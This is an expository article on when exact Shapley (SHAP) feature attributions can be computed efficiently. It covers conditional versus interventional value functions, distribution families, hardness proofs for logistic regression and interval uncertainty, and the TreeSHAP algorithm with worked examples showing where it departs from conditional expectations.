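# How the Feature Distribution Determines Whether Shapley Explanations Can Be Computed Exactly

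## What is computed, and where the feature distribution enters

A Shapley explanation divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the input features, giving each a score for its share in the result. Suppose a model that rates loan applications gives one applicant 0.8, while the average applicant gets 0.5. The explanation divides the difference of 0.3 among income, age, postcode and the model's other inputs. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in cooperative game theory in 1953, as a rule for dividing what a group of players earns together. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to model predictions in 2010, according to *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for such explanations. Most people now know the method as SHAP, a name that comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017).

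Many programs only estimate the scores, usually by sampling. Estimates scale to large models but lack formal guarantees, as Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. Whether a computer can find the exact scores in reasonable time depends on the model and on a probability distribution over inputs that the method requires. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) makes the more general point that the difficulty of producing a probabilistic explanation can change a great deal with the distribution.

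### The Shapley value

Number the features 1 to n, write N for the set of all of them, and let x be the input whose prediction needs explaining. A coalition S is a set of features whose values count as known. The value function v attaches to every coalition a number v(S), the output to expect from the model on the strength of those values alone. The score of feature i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

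The difference on the right is what feature i adds when it joins the coalition S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of S precede feature i when the features are revealed one at a time in random order. This happens in |S|!(n−|S|−1)! of the n! possible orders, because the members of S can be ordered in |S|! ways and the features after i in (n−|S|−1)! ways. The score is therefore the average change in the expected output when the value of feature i is revealed. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions with one member, and 1/3 for the pair.

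The changes along any single order add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the scores do too. In SHAP, v(N) is the prediction f(x) and v(∅) is the average prediction, so the scores add up to the difference between them.

The sum for one feature has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms. At 30 features that makes 536,870,912 coalitions, each with two values of v to work out.

### Two ways to fill in the missing features

Nothing in the formula mentions probability. The distribution enters through v, because most models cannot run on half an input, and something has to stand in for the features outside S. Lundberg and Lee proposed a conditional expectation. Let Z be a random input from the distribution P, let x_S stand for the values of x on the features in S, and let P(x_S) be the probability that a random input agrees with x on all of them. Conditional SHAP uses

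$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(Z)\mid Z_S=x_S\bigr]=\frac{1}{P(x_S)}\sum_{z\,:\,z_S=x_S}f(z)\,P(z).$$

The value v(S) is the average output over all inputs that agree with x on S. If high income goes with certain postcodes, then fixing the income changes the postcode probabilities used in the average.

Interventional SHAP fixes the features in S at their values in x and draws the others from their joint distribution, as if nobody had looked at S:

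$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S;Z_{\bar S})\bigr]=\sum_{z}P(z)\,f(x_S;z_{\bar S}).$$

Here S̄ is the set of features outside S. These features keep their dependence on one another but lose their dependence on S. This method is also called marginal SHAP or random-baseline SHAP. Baseline SHAP instead takes every missing value from a single reference input, so it needs no distribution.

When all features are independent, knowing x_S does not change the distribution of the other features, so the two value functions are equal. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional expectation, noted that exact computation was challenging, and offered the interventional formula as an approximation, which relies on this equality by assuming independence. This led to lasting confusion over names. Marzouk and colleagues observe that popular programs typically compute interventional scores, and *Verified SHAP*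 (2026) treats the interventional value function as the standard one.

### An example with two identical features

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. The model has two binary inputs and outputs the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, X₁ and X₂ are always equal, and each is 1 with probability 1/2. The input to explain is (1, 1). The table gives the value of each coalition, and the last column shows the result if the two features are instead independent, each still 1 with probability 1/2.

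| | Conditional, X₁ = X₂ | Interventional, X₁ = X₂ | Either one, independent coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v({1}) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v({2}) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v({1,2}) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of feature 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Score of feature 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

With two features, both weights are 1/2. The conditional score of feature 1 is ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4, and feature 2 has the same score because its sum has the same terms. The interventional score of feature 1 is ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = 1/2, and that of feature 2 is ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0. In every column the scores add up to 1/2, the difference between the prediction of 1 and the average of 1/2. The columns differ only in v({2}), because X₁ must be 1 when X₂ is observed to be 1, but setting X₂ to 1 leaves the distribution of X₁ unchanged.

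Janzing and colleagues consider the 1/4 that goes to feature 2 an error, because the model never uses that feature. They treat the inputs as causes of the output and ask what happens when someone sets the values of some of them, which leads to the interventional formula. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, warn that an auditor may conclude from such a score that a model uses a forbidden feature when it does not.

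*shapr* repeats the opposite complaint, that interventional SHAP runs the model on combinations of values that never occur. In the example, the interventional v({2}) averages in the output at (0, 1), an input with probability zero. A second model that outputs X₂ agrees with the first on every input that can occur, and conditional SHAP gives both models the same scores, 1/4 and 1/4. Interventional SHAP gives 1/2 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 1/2 for the second. The interventional scores are better for finding out which inputs a program reads, but there is reason to prefer the conditional ones for learning what can be inferred about the output from each feature.

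The choice matters even more for computation. Suppose a model has n features and outputs X₁. Its interventional value is x₁ for every coalition that contains feature 1 and the mean of X₁ for every other coalition, whatever the distribution. Feature 1's Shapley value is therefore x₁ minus that mean, and every other feature's is zero. The conditional value of a coalition S without feature 1 is the expected value of X₁ given x_S, which can differ across all 2ⁿ⁻¹ such coalitions. Since the model only returns one of its inputs, any difficulty in computing the conditional Shapley sum must come from the distribution.

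### Families of distributions

Specifying a distribution over n binary features with no special structure takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, which is more than a billion for 30 features. Practical work therefore relies on families of distributions that need far fewer numbers. The third column of the table gives the count for each family when every feature is binary.

| Family | Probability of an input x | Size of the description | Dependence it can express |
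|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $\prod_i P(x_i)$ | n | None |
| Naive Bayes | $P(x_1)\prod_{i\ge 2}P(x_i\mid x_1)$ | 2n − 1 | Features 2 to n depend on feature 1, and on one another only through it |
| Markov chain | $P(x_1)\prod_{i\ge 2}P(x_i\mid x_{i-1})$ | 2n − 1 | Each feature depends on the one before it, so influence travels along the order |
| Hidden Markov model, s states | $\sum_h P(h_1)P(x_1\mid h_1)\prod_{i\ge 2}P(h_i\mid h_{i-1})P(x_i\mid h_i)$ | (s − 1) + (n − 1)s(s − 1) + ns | Any that s unobserved states can carry along the order |
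| Empirical, m rows | rows equal to x, divided by m | mn table entries | Any pattern in the rows, but at most m different inputs can occur |

For 30 features, this means 30 numbers under independence, 59 for naive Bayes or a Markov chain, and 119 for a two-state hidden Markov model. In the hidden Markov formula, h runs over all sequences of unobserved states. A Markov chain needs only three numbers if it uses the same transition probabilities at every step.

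Definitions of naive Bayes differ slightly. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021), the parent is one of the features, and the table uses this definition. Marzouk and colleagues make the parent an unobserved variable.

The families overlap. The distribution with X₁ = X₂ from the example is a naive Bayes distribution, a Markov chain and the empirical distribution of a dataset with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). Marzouk and colleagues prove that hidden Markov models include the independent, Markov chain and empirical families. A hidden Markov model can represent a dataset by using its hidden state to record one row and emitting that row's entries in turn, which takes one state per row.

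Independence is popular because someone who has trained a classifier usually has no model of how the inputs arise, and Van den Broeck and colleagues note that independent features are easy to estimate. A dataset is the other convenient choice, because the training data are already available and reflect the dependencies between features.

### Polynomial time and hardness

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of its input length. For n = 100 features, n³ is one million, while 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, far more steps than any computer can carry out.

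The input consists of x, the model and the distribution, and all three count towards its length. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, for instance, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) measure running time against the number of features, the number of values a feature can take, and the total number of parameters in the model and the distribution. If the distribution is given as a full list of 2ⁿ probabilities, an algorithm can go through every input for every coalition, in roughly 4ⁿ steps, and still run in polynomial time, since 4ⁿ is the square of 2ⁿ. Whether exact computation takes polynomial time is therefore a meaningful question only for distributions with short descriptions. For a dataset, the running time may grow with the number of rows m but not like 2ⁿ.

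The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a proposed solution is quick to check. An example is number partitioning, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. The list 3, 5, 8 can be split this way, since 3 + 5 = 8. No known method finds such a split in polynomial time for every list that has one. The class #P contains the matching counting problems, such as counting the equal splits of a list. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because the count shows whether any split exists.

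A polynomial-time reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time algorithm for A that may call a solver for B repeatedly, with each call counting as one step. If B has a fast algorithm, then so does A, and if A is hard, then so is B. If two problems reduce to each other, either both can be solved in polynomial time or neither can.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and #P-hard if every problem in #P does. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) notes that a polynomial-time algorithm for any #P-hard problem would imply P = NP, meaning that every solution that is quick to check would also be quick to find. Most researchers believe P ≠ NP. A proof that SHAP is hard therefore starts from a problem already known to be hard and converts each instance of it into a model, an input and a distribution whose SHAP scores determine the answer. Van den Broeck and colleagues also use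 a yes-or-no version of SHAP, which asks whether a feature's score exceeds a given threshold. Computing the score answers this question, so if the threshold question is hard, computing the score is too.

Such results concern exact answers in the worst case. They leave room for easy instances within a hard family, and for good approximations.

### Easy probabilities, exponentially many fractions

For any single coalition S, P(x_S) is easy to compute under every family in the table. With independent features, it is a product over the members of S. In a naive Bayes distribution, it is a sum of two such products, one for each value of the parent, or a single product if the parent belongs to S. For a Markov chain, one pass along the order sums over each missing feature in turn, and for a hidden Markov model the same pass sums over the hidden states instead. For a dataset, P(x_S) is the fraction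 of rows that agree with x on S. The conditional value of a one-feature model is then no harder to compute, since if the model outputs a binary feature X₁, v(S) = P(x_S, X₁ = 1) / P(x_S).

What remains is to add up exponentially many of these fractions. A sum with 2ⁿ terms can still be short work, because

$$\sum_{S\subseteq N}\,\prod_{i\in S}u_i=\prod_{i\in N}(1+u_i),$$

with 2ⁿ terms on the left and n factors on the right. For two features this is only 1 + u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂ = (1 + u₁)(1 + u₂). The Shapley weights do little harm, since they depend on nothing but the size of S, and one such sum for each size is enough. Under naive Bayes, the numbers P(x_S) for all coalitions without the parent add up in this way to two short products.

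Conditional SHAP, however, divides by P(x_S), which differs for each coalition. With independent features, this denominator is a product and cancels factor by factor. Under naive Bayes, it is a sum of two products, and the reciprocal of that sum does not factor, so the identity no longer applies. A Markov chain has the same 2n − 1 parameters, and its denominator is also, in general, a sum over the values of missing features. We therefore cannot distinguish the two families by the length of their descriptions or by how easy it is to compute P(x_S) for one coalition at a time.

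## Independent features: the first tractable case

Independence is the only family in the table for which P(x_S) is always a single product, and several early authors assumed it. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) used sampling to avoid summing over exponentially many coalitions. Van den Broeck and colleagues list Štrumbelj and Kononenko's later work and Lundberg and Lee's paper among the studies that assumed independent features. Independence simplifies the arithmetic, and for one kind of model it removes the sum over coalitions.

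### A formula for linear models

Take a linear model f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. If the features are independent, knowing x_S leaves the mean of every other feature where it was, so

$$v(S)=w_0+\sum_{j\in S}w_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}w_j\,\mathbb{E}[X_j].$$

When feature i joins the coalition, only its own term changes, from wᵢE[Xᵢ] to wᵢxᵢ. The change is the same for every coalition, and the Shapley weights add up to 1, so

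$$\phi_i=w_i\,\bigl(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i]\bigr).$$

The closed formula for linear models goes back to *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2014). Suppose a linear loan model adds 0.002 for every thousand dollars of income. If the average income is $50,000, an applicant who earns $70,000 gets a Shapley value for income of 0.002 × 20 = 0.04, whatever the values of the other features. The same reasoning applies to any model that adds up a separate function of each feature.

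For conditional SHAP, the formula fails when the features depend on each other. In the example with two identical features, the formula gives scores of 1/2 and 0, but the conditional scores are 1/4 each.

### SHAP costs as much as the average prediction

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved a theorem for any model, linear or not, whose individual predictions take polynomial time to compute. Under independent features, computing the SHAP scores and computing the model's expected output reduce to each other in polynomial time, so one can be done in polynomial time exactly when the other can.

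One direction is easy because the scores add up to f(x) minus the average prediction. Subtracting their sum from f(x) therefore gives the average.

The other direction requires recovering a sum over exponentially many coalitions from a small number of averages. Assume that every feature is 0 or 1. We can also assume that the input to explain is (1, …, 1), since the labels 0 and 1 can be swapped for any feature. Let the model have n + 1 features, numbered 0 to n, let pⱼ be the probability that Xⱼ = 1, and consider the score of feature 0. Let f₁ and f₀ be the model with feature 0 set to 1 and 0, respectively. Both are functions of the remaining n features.

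Before feature 0 joins a coalition S, the expected output is p₀E[f₁ | x_S] + (1 − p₀)E[f₀ | x_S]. Afterwards it is E[f₁ | x_S]. The difference is (1 − p₀)(E[f₁ | x_S] − E[f₀ | x_S]). This already uses independence, because the probability that X₀ = 1 stays at p₀ whatever S contains. The Shapley weight depends only on the size of S, so coalitions of equal size can share one term:

$$\phi_0=(1-p_0)\sum_{k=0}^{n}\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}\bigl(v_k(f_1)-v_k(f_0)\bigr),\qquad v_k(G)=\sum_{|S|=k}\mathbb{E}[G\mid X_S=x_S].$$

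Here v_k(G) is the total value of all coalitions with k members when the model is G. Only 2(n + 1) such totals appear in the formula, but each is still a sum over all coalitions of its size.

### The identity behind the theorem

Choose a number z ≥ 0 and raise every probability from pⱼ to

$$p'_j=\frac{p_j+z}{1+z}.$$

Write E_z for the expected value when the features are independent with these new probabilities. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that

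$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}z^k\,v_k(G)=(1+z)^n\,\mathbb{E}_z[G].$$

The left side contains all the unknown totals, and the right side needs one average of G. To derive the identity, write out the totals and then the conditional expectations:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}z^k v_k(G)=\sum_{S}z^{|S|}\,\mathbb{E}[G\mid X_S=x_S]=\sum_{S}\frac{z^{|S|}}{P(x_S)}\sum_{y\,:\,y_S=x_S}G(y)\,P(y).$$

The next step requires P(x_S) to be a product. Under independence, it is the product of pⱼ over the members of S, so the fraction in front splits into one factor z/pⱼ for each member. Without this product form, the fraction would depend on the coalition as a whole.

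Now exchange the two sums. A fixed input y appears once for every coalition whose members all equal 1 in y, and the factors z/pⱼ add up over these coalitions by the product identity for sums over subsets:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}z^k v_k(G)=\sum_{y}G(y)\,P(y)\prod_{j\,:\,y_j=1}\Bigl(1+\frac{z}{p_j}\Bigr).$$

P(y) has a factor pⱼ for each feature that equals 1 in y and a factor 1 − pⱼ for each feature that equals 0. After the multiplication, these become pⱼ + z and 1 − pⱼ, which equal (1 + z)p′ⱼ and (1 + z)(1 − p′ⱼ). Taking out the n factors of 1 + z leaves the probability of y under the new distribution, so the remaining sum over y is E_z[G].

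A more intuitive derivation uses an independent toss of a biased coin for each feature. With probability z/(1 + z) the feature takes its value from the explained input, and otherwise its value is drawn from its usual distribution. Feature j then equals 1 with probability p′ⱼ. The features set from the explained input form a random coalition, which equals S with probability z^|S|/(1 + z)ⁿ. If the features are independent, fixing those in S doesn't change the distribution of the rest, so E_z[G] is the average of E[G | x_S] over these random coalitions. Multiplying by (1 + z)ⁿ gives the identity again. *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado, 2025) proves it in this form. This version doesn't divide by pⱼ and works for features with any finite number of values.

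### Checking it on two coins

Let G be 1 if X₁ and X₂ are both 1, and 0 otherwise, with p₁ = p₂ = 1/2. The empty coalition has the value 1/4, so v₀ = 1/4. Each coalition with one member has the value 1/2, so v₁ = 1. The pair has the value 1, so v₂ = 1. The left side of the identity is

$$\tfrac14+z+z^2=\bigl(z+\tfrac12\bigr)^2.$$

On the right side, both probabilities become (z + 1/2)/(1 + z), and the expected value of G is the square of that. Multiplying by (1 + z)² gives (z + 1/2)² once more.

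The theorem uses the identity in reverse, with the averages known and the totals unknown. At z = 0, 1 and 2 the right side equals 1/4, 9/4 and 25/4, so the totals satisfy v₀ = 1/4, v₀ + v₁ + v₂ = 9/4 and v₀ + 2v₁ + 4v₂ = 25/4. The only solution is v₀ = 1/4, v₁ = 1, v₂ = 1. In general, the left side is a polynomial of degree n in z, and its values at n + 1 different points determine its n + 1 coefficients.

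These totals are enough for a complete score. Let the model output 1 only if three fair coins X₀, X₁ and X₂ all show 1. Then f₁ is the function G above and f₀ is always 0, so the score of feature 0 is

$$\phi_0=\tfrac12\Bigl(\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac16\cdot 1+\tfrac13\cdot 1\Bigr)=\tfrac{7}{24}.$$

By symmetry the three scores are equal, and they add up to 7/8, which is the prediction of 1 minus the average of 1/8.

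For a model with 30 features, the method computes one score from 60 averages, one at each of 30 values of z for both f₁ and f₀, instead of summing over all 2²⁹ coalitions. According to Van den Broeck and colleagues, solving the linear equations then takes a number of steps that grows like n³. Because the 60 averages are of the same model under different probabilities, the reduction needs a way to compute averages under every independent distribution, not only the original one.

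Barceló and colleagues extend the result to other ways of weighting coalitions, and the same interpolation works whenever the weights depend only on coalition size. The Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight, takes even less computation. In the coin-tossing picture, all coalitions are equally likely when z = 1, so a single pair of averages is enough. For the three coins, the Banzhaf value is ½ · (3/4)² = 9/32. The average prediction can be recovered from the scores for every size-based weighting that gives the empty coalition some weight, but recovery can fail otherwise. For example, if only the largest coalition counts, each score is the difference between f(x) and the average over one feature's values, which is easy to compute even for models whose overall average is hard to compute.

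### Under independence, the model decides

The theorem reduces computing SHAP scores to computing a model's average output, which people already knew how to do for many models. A linear model's average is its output when each feature is set to its mean. A decision tree's average is the sum of each leaf's value times the probability of reaching that leaf. For example, a tree that outputs 0 if X₁ = 0, and otherwise 1 or 0.5 depending on whether X₂ is 1 or 0, has the average p₁p₂ + 0.5p₁(1 − p₂). Random forests and boosted trees average or add up many trees, so their averages can be computed from those of the individual trees. Van den Broeck and colleagues also include factorization machines, which extend linear models with products of features, and binary decision diagrams among the models whose averages are easy to compute. When the features are independent, exact SHAP scores for all of these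 models can be computed in polynomial time without a specialised algorithm such as TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee published for trees in 2018.

Logistic regression is missing from the list, although it is just a linear model followed by the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that its average output is #P-hard to compute even if the features are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. They reduce from the problem of counting the ways to split a list of whole numbers k₁, …, kₙ with total 2c into two parts with equal sums. The reduction builds a logistic regression with weights mkᵢ and constant term −m/2 − mc, where m is a large number. Each input selects the numbers whose feature is 1. If the selected numbers add up to more than c, the output is almost 1; otherwise it is almost 0.

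For the list 3, 5, 8 we have c = 8, and m = 10 is large enough. The weights are 30, 50 and 80, and the constant term is −85. Of the eight inputs, the three that select numbers summing to more than 8 have outputs close to 1. The two that select a sum of exactly 8 have output σ(−5) ≈ 0.0067, and the other three outputs are practically zero. The average is about 0.377. Whenever a set sums to more than c, its complement sums to less, so the number of sets that sum to exactly c is close to 2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ times the average. In this example, 8 − 16 × 0.377 ≈ 1.97, which rounds to 2, for the sets {8} and {3, 5}. A fast method for averages would count equal splits for any list, so by the theorem a fast method for SHAP scores would too. The same hardness result applies to neural networks with sigmoid activations, because logistic regression is the single-neuron case.

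The reduction in the proof needs an answer precise enough to detect a difference of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is how much one more split of a list of 100 numbers changes the average. Someone who wants to know whether a feature's score is nearer 0.2 or 0.3 does not need that precision, and sampling quickly gives a rough average of a logistic regression.

In all these cases the difficulty comes from the model. When features depend on each other, conditional SHAP can be hard to compute even for a model that uses only one feature.

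### Probabilities with a margin of error

The theorem takes the probabilities pⱼ as given, but in practice they have to be estimated from data. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where each pⱼ is only known to lie in some interval. The features are binary and independent, and the model outputs 0 or 1. The possible distributions then form a box with one dimension per feature, and each score is a function on that box.

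Their example is a model with features x, y and z that outputs 1 if at most one feature is 1. For the input (0, 0, 0), the score of feature z works out to

$$\phi_z=\tfrac16\,p_z\,(3p_x+3p_y-4p_xp_y).$$

With p_x = p_y = 1/2 and p_z = 3/4, feature z has a score of 0.25 and the other two have 0.1875 each. If p_z is 1/4 instead, z's score drops to about 0.08 and the others drop to about 0.15 each, so z goes from the most important feature to the least important even though the model and the input are the same.

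The formula contains no squares or higher powers of any probability, and this is true in general. Under independence, E[f | x_S] is a sum over the ways to fill in the missing features, and each missing feature contributes one factor, pⱼ or 1 − pⱼ. Such a polynomial is called multilinear, because it is a straight-line function of each variable when the others are fixed. A straight line over an interval is highest at one of the ends, so moving each probability in turn to the end that gives the higher score never lowers the score. The maximum therefore lies at a corner of the box, and so does the minimum. For example, if p_y = 1, p_x lies between 1/3 and 1/2, and p_z lies between 1/3 and 2/3, the score of z is largest at p_x = 1/3, p_z = 2/3, where it is 8/27, and smallest at p_x = 1/2, p_z = 1/3, where it is 5/36.

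A box over n features has 2ⁿ corners, which is 1,073,741,824 for 30 features. Checking one corner takes polynomial time if the model's SHAP scores are tractable, so deciding whether a score can reach a given threshold in the box is in NP. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that this problem is also NP-hard, even for decision trees, whose scores are tractable at every point of the box.

### The reduction from vertex cover

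A vertex cover of a network is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every edge. Deciding whether a network has a cover of at most k nodes is NP-hard. Cifuentes and colleagues turn the network into a decision tree with one binary feature per node and two extra features, x₀ and w. The input to explain is all zeros, and the question is about the score of x₀. In the distribution, x₀ is always 1, w is 1 with a fixed probability ε, and each node's feature is 1 with a probability that may be anything from 0 to 1.

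The model outputs 1 in only two cases, both of which require x₀ to be 1. In the first, w is 0 and exactly two nodes are 1, with an edge joining them. In the second, w is 1 and all nodes are 0. Adding x₀ to a coalition fixes it at 0, so the expected output falls to 0. The score of x₀ is therefore minus a weighted average of v(S) over the coalitions S without x₀, and it is highest where the model is least likely, on this average, to output 1.

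At a corner, each node has probability 0 or 1. Let C be the set of nodes with probability 0. If C misses an edge, both ends have probability 1, and the edge lowers the score by at least a fixed amount, the Shapley weight of a coalition with n − 1 members. The inputs with w = 1 lower the score by an amount proportional to ε that grows with the size of C. Cifuentes and colleagues choose ε so that, when C has k nodes, this amount equals the minimum penalty for a missed edge, and they set the threshold at minus that amount. The score then reaches the threshold exactly when C has at most k nodes and covers every edge.

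The smallest interesting network has three nodes in a row, with edges a–b and b–c. Node b alone covers both edges, so we set k = 1. There are five features, and the construction gives ε = 2/5 and a threshold of −1/30 ≈ −0.033. The table lists all eight corners.

| Nodes with probability 0 | Edges missed | Score of x₀ |
|---|---|---|
| none | a–b and b–c | −0.147 |
| a alone, or c alone | one | −0.267 |
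| b alone | none | −0.033 |
| any two nodes | none | −0.067 |
| all three | none | −0.200 |

Only the corner for b reaches the threshold. The decision tree needs one path to an output of 1 for each edge and one more for w, so it stays small even for large networks, and all the difficulty comes from choosing the corner. For decision trees, it is just as hard to determine whether a score can change sign within the box, or to determine whether it can be exactly zero. It is also hard to confirm that one feature ranks at least as high as another everywhere in the box.

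The proof uses the widest possible intervals for the nodes. The problem might be easier with narrow intervals, such as those from a large sample, but the reduction does not show whether it is.

### House prices in California

With few features, one can compute the scores at every corner. Cifuentes and colleagues did this for the California Housing dataset, which has 20,640 entries and eight features. They made each numerical feature binary according to whether it was above its average, did the same with the house value, and trained a decision tree that predicted the value class with 80.0% accuracy. To simulate uncertainty, they drew a fraction of the data five times and estimated each feature's frequency from each draw. The median of the five estimates became the middle of the feature's interval, and their standard deviation set its half-width. They then computed the scores of 20 random entries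 at all 256 corners.

For one of these entries, location relative to the ocean and median income were always the two most important features. With draws of 0.4% of the data, about 80 entries each, location came first at 252 corners and income at the other 4. With draws of 6.4%, the intervals for location and income no longer overlapped, so location was certain to come first. The order of latitude and longitude was still uncertain, with latitude ranked below longitude at 179 of the 256 corners.

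The order of two features can be certain even when their intervals overlap. At 0.4%, the interval for housing age overlapped those for longitude, latitude and population, but age never ranked below them at any corner of the box. The difference between two scores is a multilinear polynomial, so if one score is at least as high as the other at every corner, it is at least as high throughout the box.

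The full ranking still depended on the choice of distribution for 10 of the 20 entries when each draw took 12.8% of the data. Even the top three features were not settled for 4 entries when each draw took 6.4%.

These numbers probably understate the uncertainty. An interval of one standard deviation either side, estimated from five draws, can easily miss the true frequency. Cifuentes and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no reason to expect the housing features to be independent, and latitude and longitude are clearly dependent in a state that runs from north-west to south-east. Every point in the box is an independent distribution, so the intervals account for sampling error in the eight separate frequencies but not for error from ignoring the dependence between features.

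## 2018 to 2020: a fast algorithm for trees and what it really computes

Decision trees are among the models whose exact SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time when features are independent. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) claimed the same for dependent features. Its algorithm, TreeSHAP, was meant to compute conditional SHAP exactly. TreeSHAP needs no separate distribution because it takes its probabilities from the row counts stored in a trained tree. The popular boosted-tree programs XGBoost and LightGBM soon included it. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) repeated the claim and stated that finding exact Shapley values for trees is not NP-hard.

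### The walk down the tree

For every node, a trained tree stores how many training rows reached it. To find v(S), TreeSHAP starts at the root and applies one of three rules at each node:

- If the node tests a feature in S, it follows the branch that the input x takes.
- If the node tests a feature outside S, it works out both branches and averages them, weighting each by the share of the node's training rows that went that way.
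- If the node is a leaf, it returns the leaf's value.

Lundberg and colleagues use a tree that scores the risk of a disease. It tests for fever, then for cough, and outputs 80 for a patient with both and 0 for everyone else. Each of the four leaves holds a quarter of the training rows. For a patient with both symptoms, v(∅) = 20 and v({fever, cough}) = 80. If only the fever is known, the walk takes the fever branch and averages 80 and 0, which gives 40. If only the cough is known, it averages 80 from the fever branch and 0 from the no-fever branch, which again gives 40. Each symptom's Shapley value is ½(40 − 20) + ½(80 − 40) = 30.

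The researchers showed this tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split. But each leaf holds a quarter of the rows, so fever and cough are independent, and the example cannot reveal a mistake in handling dependent features.

### Why the sum collapses

Done separately for every coalition, the walk would still take exponential time. TreeSHAP avoids this by looking at one leaf at a time. Take a leaf ℓ with value c_ℓ and a feature j tested on the path to it. Let oⱼ be 1 if x passes every test of feature j on that path, and 0 otherwise. Let zⱼ be the product of the row shares at those tests. The walk then gives

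$$v(S)=\sum_{\ell}c_\ell\prod_{j\in \text{path}(\ell),\;j\in S}o_j\prod_{j\in \text{path}(\ell),\;j\notin S}z_j.$$

Each feature on the path contributes one factor that depends only on whether that feature is in S, and the product of these factors is not divided by P(x_S). The coefficient of tᵏ in the polynomial ∏(zⱼ + oⱼt), taken over the features on the path, is therefore the total for all coalitions of size k. TreeSHAP multiplies this polynomial by one factor at each step down the tree. At the leaf, it removes each feature's factor in turn to compute that feature's score.

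In the disease example, only the leaf with value 80 matters, and both symptoms have z = ½ and o = 1. Removing the factor for fever leaves ½ + t, so the total is ½ for the empty coalition and 1 for the coalition with cough. Each total has a Shapley weight of ½, so the weighted sum is ¾. Multiplying by 80 and by o − z = ½ gives 30, as before.

The number of steps grows as TLD² for T trees with at most L leaves and depth D. Lundberg and colleagues explained one prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. On a kidney disease dataset with 333 features, sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce estimates with little noise, according to the 2019 paper.

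The researchers checked the fast version against the slow walk on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features. The results agreed, but both versions use the same branch weights, so the check could not show whether the walk computes a conditional expectation.

### What the branch weights leave out

TreeSHAP does not always compute the correct conditional expectation when the features are dependent. For example, suppose a tree over the two identical features from before tests only X₁. For the input (1, 1) and the coalition {2}, X₁ is unknown, so the algorithm averages the two branches with weights ½ and ½ and returns 1/2. The correct conditional value is 1. TreeSHAP therefore gives the two features scores of 1/2 and 0 instead of 1/4 each. These are also the interventional scores, because the two calculations are the same for a tree with a single test.

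The 2018 paper describes each leaf's weight as the proportion of training rows *matching the known values* that fall into that leaf. Those weights would be correct, but the paper's pseudocode uses all the rows that reached a node, whether or not they match.

Van den Broeck and colleagues published a counterexample after online discussions had pointed out the problem. Their dataset has six rows: (0, 0) twice, (0, 1) once, (1, 0) once and (1, 1) twice. The tree tests X₁ and then X₂, and the goal is the expected output given X₂ = 0. Three rows have X₂ = 0, and X₁ is 0 in two of them, so the output at (0, 0) should have weight 2/3 and the output at (1, 0) weight 1/3. TreeSHAP weights them equally because half of all rows have X₁ = 0.

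The walk does not apply Bayes' rule. Observing X₂ = 0 makes it more likely that the row went left at the root, because two thirds of the rows on the left have X₂ = 0, compared with one third on the right. But the walk tests X₂ below the root and does not then update the root's weights. A correct calculation would multiply each branch by the probability of the known values further down and then divide by P(x_S).

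The counterexample doesn't specify the tree's outputs, so we assume it outputs 1 at (0, 0) and 0 elsewhere. We explain the input (0, 0). A tree that tests X₂ first can compute the same function, so the table includes both orders.

| | Conditional | Interventional | TreeSHAP, X₁ tested first | TreeSHAP, X₂ tested first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| v({1}) | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
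| v({2}) | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| v({1,2}) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of feature 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/4 |
| Score of feature 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 |

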